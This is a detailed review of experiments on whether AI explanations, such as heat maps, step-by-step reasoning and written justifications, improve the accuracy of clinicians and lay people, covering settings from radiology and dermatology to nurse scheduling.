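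Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here the participants had to judge by eye. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They had no help from the model in the first stage, saw its estimate in the second, and saw its estimate with an explanation in the third. The model compared parts of the image with parts of images from its training data, and the explanation showed the closest matches with heat maps.

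When the clinicians saw the model's estimates, their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, but this further drop could easily be due to chance. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may also have contributed. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its answers.

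The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. Six became more accurate with explanations, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. One of the four reported losing interest in the model's estimates after seeing the explanations. Another already agreed with all the model's estimates and saw no use for an explanation if the model had been proved accurate.

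In this study, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose errors had shrunk (the correlation between rating and change in error was −0.74). With only ten participants, this correlation is uncertain. The clinicians gave these ratings after they had finished, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital that surveyed its staff before buying the software would therefore have learned little about whom the explanations would help.

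Other work has found a weaker link between opinion and behaviour. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked while they considered a model's recommendations, and found no correlation between how useful they said the explanations were and how much attention they paid to them. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes comparative work in which people's sense that a system was explainable was closely associated with their trust in it, but only modestly with their accuracy.

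Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles that required choosing the missing piece of a pattern. Participants first answered alone, then saw the model's answer, and then an explanation. They could change their answer after each step.

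| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy improved when people saw the prediction. Adding the explanation did not improve it further, but slightly raised their confidence, which the prediction alone had not done. This increase was unhelpful because a doctor who feels surer of a diagnosis may be less inclined to order another test or ask a colleague. Anyone judging the explanation by a confidence questionnaire would still count the increase as a success.

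### Attention and acceptance

For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built software that proposes changes to nurses' shift plans, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift is likely to have too many staff. Ward managers usually make these plans weeks ahead and have to balance the number of staff against legal limits on working time. The researchers tested the software with 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. Each participant considered six suggestions with explanations and six without, while wearing glasses that tracked their gaze. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing".

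Participants liked the explanations, though three never noticed them. Of the 49 remarks about explanations in this part of the study, 32 were positive and four negative, and five people said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed.

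The glasses did record a change in where people looked. With explanations, the median share of viewing time on the list of suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that participants used the explanations as a substitute for checking the plan themselves. Their worry is reasonable, because a planner would need to look at the plan to see that a suggestion leaves an inexperienced nurse alone at night. But the explanations also gave participants more text to read, and extra time on one part of the screen lowers the share for the rest. Average time on the plan fell from 124 seconds to 104, but the researchers did not find that change reliable. The experiment shows that people can approve of explanations without changing how much advice they accept. It can't show whether the shift in attention did any harm,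 because the researchers did not measure the quality of the finished schedules.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that doctors accepted a model's advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than when it came with SHAP values or no explanation. The 63 surgeons and physicians in the study had experience of prescribing blood products before surgery, and they made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the advice. Acceptance was also correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability ratings.

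This is useful evidence about what persuades doctors, and it suggests that a list of SHAP values is a poor way to explain a prediction to them. It doesn't establish that the clinical explanation improved their decisions, because acceptance measures only how much they relied on the model. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 12 of the 20. A doctor who can't tell when the model is right, and accepts its answer in half of these cases, will get about 10 of them right. If an explanation raises this doctor's acceptance to 70%, the number will rise to about 10.8. If the model is right in only eight of the 20, the same explanation will lower the number from about 10 to about 9.2.

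In this example, acceptance rises by 20 percentage points, but overall accuracy changes by less than one point, and whether it rises or falls depends on the model. The same arithmetic may be part of why Haag's average is so close to zero.

A high rate of agreement with a model is easiest to misread when the model is often wrong. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians in Pavia predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Each clinician saw ten cases with three kinds of explanation and rated how understandable and useful each explanation was. They preferred SHAP for its simplicity. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with an average of 86% of all the predictions. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must also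 have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones.

This figure is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The study also had no group that saw only the predictions, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often without explanations. Still, the preference ratings alone would not have shown a manager that the clinicians were agreeing with so many doubtful predictions.

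People may be satisfied with an explanation just because they were given one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that users could act on with placebo explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. Users' satisfaction did not depend on which kind they received or on how well they performed. This fits the hotel review experiment described earlier, in which highlighting random words produced most of the benefit of highlighting the right ones.

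### The case for explanations

An average over 33 studies may understate the benefit of well-designed explanations because it mixes them with poor ones. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) examined 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical tools. Typical studies had fewer than 25 clinicians, and over 80% used general-purpose methods applied to a finished model, such as SHAP or Grad-CAM (which produces heat maps), so few tested an explanation built around a particular clinical decision. Haag also argues that the same type of explanation may help with one task and hinder another. When Cohen and colleagues moved from visual puzzles to logic questions from a law school admission test, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, although each group had only 20 people.

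But the argument about study quality can also support the opposite conclusion, since Haag found that the more careful studies reported smaller benefits. Chance would explain only about half of the variation between Haag's 68 estimates, but most of the rest came from just five of them. When Haag removed those five, the share that chance would not explain fell to 15% and the average was 0.10. Most experiments are therefore consistent with a small benefit, and there is little sign that large benefits in some settings were cancelling out harm in others.

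Another defence is that explanations can add little in many tasks, as Guo and colleagues found with the beer and book reviews. They propose first running a pilot without explanations, then choosing the explanations that contain the most information that participants overlooked. If researchers did this routinely, the average effect might well rise. But a lack of room for improvement can't account for every disappointing result. In the ultrasound study, clinicians with explanations still made errors five days larger than the model's. In the visual puzzles, participants knew that the model was right about 76% of the time, but fewer than half of their final answers were correct.

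Most experiments are also too short for people to learn much from explanations. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task to help with later ones, and the ultrasound study recorded only immediate reactions to an unfamiliar format. A sonographer who used the same display for a year might learn which of its matches to take seriously. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found some indirect support for this when they reanalysed Vaccaro and colleagues' data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Explanations were associated with better results only where participants were also told the right answers, although no experiment had varied that feedback at random.

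An explanation might be useful even if it didn't improve accuracy, for instance if it saved time. Haag's analysis counted only correct decisions, so it could not detect such a benefit. The ultrasound study recorded time and found no saving. Clinicians took an average of 17.2 seconds per image with the model's estimate alone and 19.6 seconds when they also saw the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

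Accountability is the argument for explanations that depends least on whether they make decisions more accurate. A patient who is refused a treatment may be owed a reason, and a hospital investigating a death may need to know what the software responded to, whether or not this information would have helped the doctor at the time. Lawmakers have taken up this idea in the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Nicolson and colleagues object that this requirement assumes explanations will improve oversight, when four of the ten clinicians in their study did worse with explanations.

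The objection applies to overseeing single decisions as they are made. Explanations might still help people who review decisions afterwards, but there is little evidence on this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. A direct test would give reviewers a set of past decisions, some faulty, and count how many faults they found with and without explanations.

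An explanation used to investigate why a model failed has to describe the model's workings correctly. A doctor can benefit from a heat map that happens to highlight the diseased part of a lung, even if it doesn't reflect how the model works, but the same heat map may mislead an investigator. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which many heat-map methods gave explanations that did not depend on the underlying model. They also cite research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

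## Which explanations help which readers?

Explanations have a small benefit on average, but their effect could vary widely between readers. Reasons that help a specialist catch a mistake might lead a patient to accept one. Two large experiments on written explanations seem to support opposite designs. In one, radiologists did best when they saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning. In the other, primary care physicians improved most when they saw a prediction without any reasons.

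### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short case description and one or two scans. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model that can also read images. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities, ordered from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. The step-by-step output gave a chain of reasons leading to a single diagnosis.

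| Help | Radiologists | Average length | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no help, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | |
| Standard output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first item, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

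Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). All three groups found their help about equally useful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which format was best.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses before settling on one. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and tumours in her liver. The cause was a melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step output included this diagnosis, but the list began with metastatic carcinoma and left out melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

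The radiologists' behaviour fits that account. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its justification was sound. With the standard output, they followed wrong diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases. However, the model made different mistakes in the two formats. Seven of its lists began with a wrong diagnosis, while five of its standard outputs were wrong, and some of the extra errors may have been harder to spot.

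The model's varying accuracy also complicates the main result. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got 16 cases right instead of 15. If the extra right answer came on a case that radiologists would otherwise have missed, and nine in ten of them followed it, that alone would raise the group's accuracy by 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point gap. The standard output also sometimes included some explanation. For the woman with the eye tumour, it mentioned the main findings and suggested that the cancer might have started as a melanoma in the eye.

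Spitzer and colleagues accounted for the model's accuracy in two ways. They first ran a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in each case. The step-by-step group's odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the standard group (P = 0.016). For a radiologist who would otherwise get 70% of cases right, that would mean getting about 79% right.

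They then looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without help. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where help made the most difference, which is a fair objection because readers who are already right nine times in ten have little room to improve. But in the omitted cases, the model's answers or reasons varied in quality between formats, so a better result there can't be credited to the format alone.

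Two further adjustments are harder to interpret. When the researchers controlled for decision time and for the length of the outputs and answers, the gap between step-by-step reasoning and the standard output shrank to 2.5 points. But length is part of how the formats differ, so this adjustment may remove some of the effect it was meant to test. After a separate adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills, the reported gap is 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081). The paper gives the same figures for the standard output's gain over no help. If they belong only to that comparison, the gap would be 8.1 points, because the step-by-step group's gain over no help in that analysis was 15.1 points.

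Spitzer and colleagues regard the varying accuracy as a strength of the design, because different prompts do produce different answers in practice. This is a good argument if the reader is a hospital choosing a prompt, which needs to know the total effect of each one. Step-by-step prompting had the best total effect. But a designer who already has a model's diagnosis and is deciding whether to show the reasons too needs an experiment in which the diagnosis stays the same.

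The researchers argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the standard output. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, about as many as with the standard output. When the diagnosis was right and the explanation sound, both groups followed it about 90% of the time. The groups differed most on right diagnoses with faulty explanations, of which radiologists followed 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the standard output. If they had been checking each step, the faulty steps should have discouraged some of them from following the diagnosis. The reasoning may have made them more willing to accept right diagnoses without helping them spot wrong ones.

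Specialists gained as well. Among radiologists reading cases within their own subspecialty, Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 13.0 points over no help, the standard output by 7.9 and the list by 3.7. The order was the same in the whole group.

### Skin photographs, lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, avoided the problem of changing answers by taking predictions from an image model and varying only what appeared beside them. Participants saw the prediction with only its confidence, or with a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

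In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. By design, the model was right on ten of the photographs and wrong on two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without help to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | All cases | Model right | Model wrong |
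|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would be expected if explanations mainly make people follow the model more often. The differences in the first column could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the prediction alone, and that difference probably was not due to chance (P = 0.035).

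Whether written explanations are worth adding for such readers therefore depends on how often the model is right. With explanations, they gained 4.8 more points on right predictions and lost 6.5 more on wrong ones than with the prediction alone. For a model that is right in 10 of 12 cases, that is a net gain of 2.9 points. If the gains and losses per case stayed the same, there would be a net loss once the model was right less than about 58% of the time. A company could test its explanations with an accurate model and truthfully report a benefit, then harm decisions by using the same design with a weaker model.

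Average accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight, although missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than making a needless appointment. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those must have risen by only about one point. The help therefore mostly reduced false alarms, which is still useful.

The written explanations rarely described signs that were not there. In one case, the model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Harmless moles can be uneven too, but a reader without medical training would not know how much weight to give the mismatch. Checking the text for false statements would therefore miss much of the problem. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the model was right, lay people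 gained more from low-quality written explanations than from low-quality heat maps or similar images.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible conditions from a photograph alone, without the patient's age or history. The photographs covered 34 conditions, and the model was right on about 79% of them. Without the model's help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Its help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, but the gain was 25.8 points when physicians saw only the prediction and 17.7 when they also saw a written explanation.

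That difference of 8.1 points is the basis for the claim that physicians do best without explanations, but it could easily be due to chance (P = 0.268). The interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The experiment provides no evidence that written explanations made physicians more accurate, and too little to conclude that the explanations made them less accurate.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that medical expertise protects people from a model's errors, but the physicians' accuracy may already have been too low to fall much. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway is no less accurate after copying the model's wrong answer, so accuracy alone can't separate those who resisted the model from those who followed it. A more informative measure would be how often physicians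 typed the wrong diagnosis the model had suggested.

Caution also limited how much the physicians gained. With help, their first answer was right about a third of the time, far less often than the model's. The share of cases with the right condition anywhere in their three answers rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so they often listed it without putting it first.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of expertise more fairly by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They counted participants as deferential if they got some cases right when the model was right but none when it was wrong. Deference was more common among students than physicians, and among people with little expertise in skin disease than those with more.

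The measure is weak, though. Most participants saw only two or three wrong predictions, and people who ignored the model but missed those cases would still count as deferential. Someone working alone with the physicians' unaided accuracy of 11.5% would have about a 78% chance of missing two cases in a row. People who are worse at the task are more likely to miss these few cases and be classed as deferential. The students may therefore have looked more deferential partly because they knew less. It is also unsurprising that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others).

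Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without any help. A primary care physician who knows which diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist, so this could matter even if the first diagnosis is no better. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, explanations only made people more confident.

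The main results did not change when *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's news item *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* puts the lay participants' gain and loss with written explanations at about 13% and 21%, the same as in the preprint. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, likewise reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

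### Whether to show the answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied whether the person or the model answered first. In half of the conditions, people gave a diagnosis before seeing the model's. In the other half, people saw the model's answer from the start and then reconsidered the case with it hidden. Both groups therefore made two decisions about each photograph and had received the same information by the end.

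The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The gap was 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, and both could be due to chance. The interval for physicians was wide, ranging from nine points in one direction to five in the other.

Seeing the model's answer first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay people rose by an average of 8.4 points, though this could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. These figures rely on the same weak measure of deference. According to the preprint's summary, both groups also did worse on cases the model got wrong when they saw its answer first. If so, they must have done better on other cases to end with the same average accuracy. Columbia DBMI and Zewe both report the greater deference, but neither mentions that final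 accuracy was the same.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little if they came afterwards. Both can be right, because early advice may have more influence, which is good when the advice is right and bad when it is wrong. If so, a hospital with a very accurate model would lose some of the model's benefit by delaying its answers.

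### Boxes, examples and tumour outlines

Explanations of images can direct attention without text. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. Others saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw the example. The box group also spent less time considering the advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was about 25% in both groups.

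Radiologists benefited from the box only when the advice was shown with low confidence, while physicians from internal and emergency medicine benefited only when it was shown with high confidence. Radiologists may not need a box to find an obvious pneumonia. The other physicians may have benefited at high confidence because the researchers had drawn those boxes more precisely. No group saw advice without an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either kind of explanation was better than none. The experiment does suggest that medical training alone doesn't protect people from bad advice, since 132 of the 220 physicians were radiologists.

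Showing clinicians where a tumour is may lower their accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without help, then ten with each of four displays that gave progressively more information.

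| Display | Change in accuracy compared with the diagnosis alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and the probability of each class | +0.5 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | −7.3 |
| The same, with more and less certain parts of the location marked | −6.8 |

Accuracy was 73.6% with the diagnosis alone, and every display was better than no help. The last two falls in accuracy were statistically significant. Clinicians also took longer to use the most detailed display and found it harder to understand than the diagnosis alone. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, from simplest to most detailed, which weakens the study. Clinicians had already judged 30 images before they saw tumour locations, so tiredness could have lowered their accuracy. The later images could also have been harder.

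*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a second report on the same clinicians, found that they were more stressed when they saw the tumour's location than when they saw only the diagnosis. When the model's confidence was below 90%, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer.

The report's most striking claim, that high model confidence made clinicians over-reliant and less accurate, may result from a misprint. Compared with advice that had no confidence figure, accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high confidence (P = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low confidence (P = 0.675). The two estimates were about equally precise for the other outcomes, but here they would be only if the two P-values were swapped. The statistically significant result would then be that clinicians did worse on images where the model's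 confidence was low, which would be expected if those images were harder.

Dermatologists, on the other hand, have gained from explanations, a clear counterexample to the idea that experts do best with a bare prediction. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged images with predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of diseased cases and the share of healthy cases judged correctly, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations (P = 0.013). Individual results varied, as they had in the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

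### Persuasion and the appearance of reasoning

If written explanations work mainly by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have stronger effects. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants. Each participant saw facts about 20 people and judged either whether each student would pass a course or whether each adult earned more than a certain income. A language model supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot.

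Accuracy didn't change detectably as the language became more persuasive, although the researchers had predicted it would fall. Reliance increased, most clearly for neutral explanations, and seemed to level off at the extreme, where exaggerated language may have put people off. Even a neutrally worded explanation can therefore sway its reader.

A further, unplanned analysis suggests why higher reliance did not improve accuracy. Compared with people who saw predictions alone, people who saw explanations followed more of the model's right predictions, but the increase for wrong predictions was at least as large. They were still more likely to follow right predictions than wrong ones, but the difference was smaller.

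Participants saw the right answer after every decision. This might have been expected to help, because Berger and colleagues had found that explanations were associated with better results in experiments that gave such feedback. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, or participants may have learned more from the feedback about the task than about when to doubt an explanation.

People also took longer with extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they saw its prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive versions. This difference could be due to chance.

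*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why displayed reasoning might lead people to defer to a system. According to the theory, text that proceeds step by step or takes back an earlier assumption resembles a person thinking, so readers find it natural to treat the system as something that can judge. They defer to it only if they also believe that it knows more than they do. The paper cites an earlier study in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

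The paper also argues that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. The displayed steps may not describe the process that produced the answer, and even an accurate account of how the model reached a wrong answer may not lead the reader to reject it. Lack and colleagues did not run an experiment. They accept that deference depends on the user and the task, and cite the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study as people who resisted it.

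As with heat maps, the first objection matters less when diagnosing a single case than when investigating the model. The second objection is stronger, but the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment are a partial exception. They rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same share as with the standard output, so the reasoning neither noticeably misled them nor helped them catch errors.

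### Why the results for radiologists and primary care physicians differ

Chance may explain some of the disagreement between the two large experiments. Compared with a plainer display, written reasoning changed radiologists' accuracy by between 0.3 and 14.2 points and primary care physicians' accuracy by between −20.7 and 4.4 points. A real benefit of one to four points would fit both results. If part of the radiologists' gain also came from better answers, little disagreement may remain to be explained.

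If the difference is real, the source of the explanations is a more likely reason than the accuracy of the models, which were right in a similar share of cases. For the radiologists, one model produced both the diagnosis and the reasons. For the physicians, a language model had to justify an answer that a separate image model had already given, even when that answer was wrong.

The form of the answer can't explain the difference either, because both groups typed their diagnoses. But it may help explain why wrong advice reduced lay people's accuracy so much and primary care physicians' so little. When there are only two options, switching away from a correct answer of "harmless mole" always makes the reader wrong, and rejecting a wrong prediction always makes the reader right. A physician who can enter any diagnosis may reject the model's wrong one and still be wrong, so good judgement about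 the advice may not improve accuracy. No experiment described here gave the same kind of reader the same cases both with two options and with an open answer.

Researchers have tested expertise more than any other explanation for why readers differ, and the results don't fit a simple rule. Radiologists working in their own subspecialties benefited from written reasons, so such reasons can help experts. The primary care physicians were experts in medicine but not in skin disease, as their unaided accuracy shows. They may have known enough to distrust a fluent paragraph but too little to judge whether it was right. The comparison with medical students supports the idea that expertise matters somewhat, though the measure of deference may not have separated following the model from being bad at the task.

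The overall pattern best fits the idea that readers benefit from reasons they can check. The radiologists had the patient's history as well as the scans, and could compare each step of the explanation with both. The physicians had only a photograph, so they had little way to check a statement that a patch of skin looked typical of a disease. Lay people also had the photographs, but didn't know enough to judge what an uneven border meant. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied how easily readers could check the reasons.

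A direct test would show every reader the same model answers, some of them wrong. One group would see reasons that cite findings they could look for in the case, a second would see equally long and fluent reasons with nothing to check, and a third would see no reasons. If checking helps, the first group should reject more of the wrong answers than the second. If fluent text is enough to persuade people, the first two groups should both accept more of the model's answers, right and wrong, than the third.

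## Why do people miss a model's mistakes, and what helps them catch more?

Many designers hope that explanations will help people notice a model's mistakes. If a model diagnoses pneumonia but its heat map highlights the patient's collarbone, the doctor should see that the model used the wrong part of the image and ignore the diagnosis. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US Food and Drug Administration guidance similarly calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

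Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this hope in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. As The Hospitalist reports, each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and in some cases they saw a model's rating of each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see these ratings with a heat map over the chest X-ray and 231 to see them without one.

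Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had trained others to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps showed this flaw by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A standard model's prediction raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heat map. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help them recover.

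The explanations in the trial had a good chance of helping, because the heat maps showed the flaw that clinicians needed to notice and clinicians could also compare the model's answer with the patient's symptoms. Jabbour points out that they had to understand what a heat map is as well as what this one showed. A physician who doesn't know that a sound model would have relied mainly on the lungs may take yellow over a bone for noise.

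### Open formulas and faulty explanations

Showing people a model's whole formula can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online participants to price New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model calculated each estimate, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom, while others saw the same estimates without the formula. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

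People who could see the formula had the information to spot this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people without the formula. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country. Participants did understand the model, and those who saw a formula with only two inputs predicted its estimates better than everyone else.

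The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price, but the researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula made larger errors in pricing the real apartment than people who saw only the estimate, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

Explanations can also contain mistakes. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. They each saw 20 cases with the advice alone, 20 with an added heat map, 20 with an added written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, separately from whether the advice was right.

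Across all cases, accuracy did not differ detectably between the four displays. When the advice was wrong, however, participants with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Wrong advice misled participants most when its written explanation was mostly correct. They were then about 10% more likely to agree with the model than if they had seen no explanation.

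Explanations helped when good ones accompanied right answers and poor ones accompanied wrong answers, because participants then had reason to accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. In these matched cases, participants were 7.1 points more accurate with text and a heat map together than with text alone, and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heat map alone. In mismatched cases, a heat map lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

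Kayser and colleagues call the combined display the most useful. But a hospital can't show it only in matched cases, because identifying those cases requires knowing the right answer. The combined display also took the most time, at 43.1 seconds per case compared with 36.0 for advice alone.

### Why people overlook the signs

One reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign that a model is competent, which gives them less reason to look for its mistakes. The participants in the X-ray study thought they were using four different models, although the same model had made all the predictions. They judged the one with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations. On average, they ranked text as the best display and heat maps as the worst, below no explanation.

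Checking a model also takes effort, which is usually wasted when the model is good, and a complicated display makes checking harder. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw the formula were too busy with it to notice the apartment's unusual layout. In a further experiment, they added a note pointing out the layout to some participants. For these participants, seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage, so they could correct the model once they had noticed the problem.

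Heat maps show which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not how the model interpreted it. A highlighted patch over the lower left lung looks the same whether the model has correctly detected pneumonia or misclassified a harmless shadow as pneumonia. The map reveals only gross errors, such as a patch outside the lung.

Someone who notices a bad explanation may still be right to follow the model's advice. Suppose that a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that its explanation looks wrong in 30% of the cases it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Then 36 explanations will look wrong, but 24 of them will accompany right answers. Since the advice is right in two-thirds of those 36 cases, overruling it makes sense only for someone who would be right more often on the same cases. That requires independent evidence, such as a physical examination or their own unaided reading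 of the X-ray.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions to the extent that people can use them to verify the model's answer. In the paper's example, a person has to decide whether any route leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and the model answers yes. Without an explanation, the person must trust this answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the model also draws a route, the person can check within seconds whether it crosses a wall.

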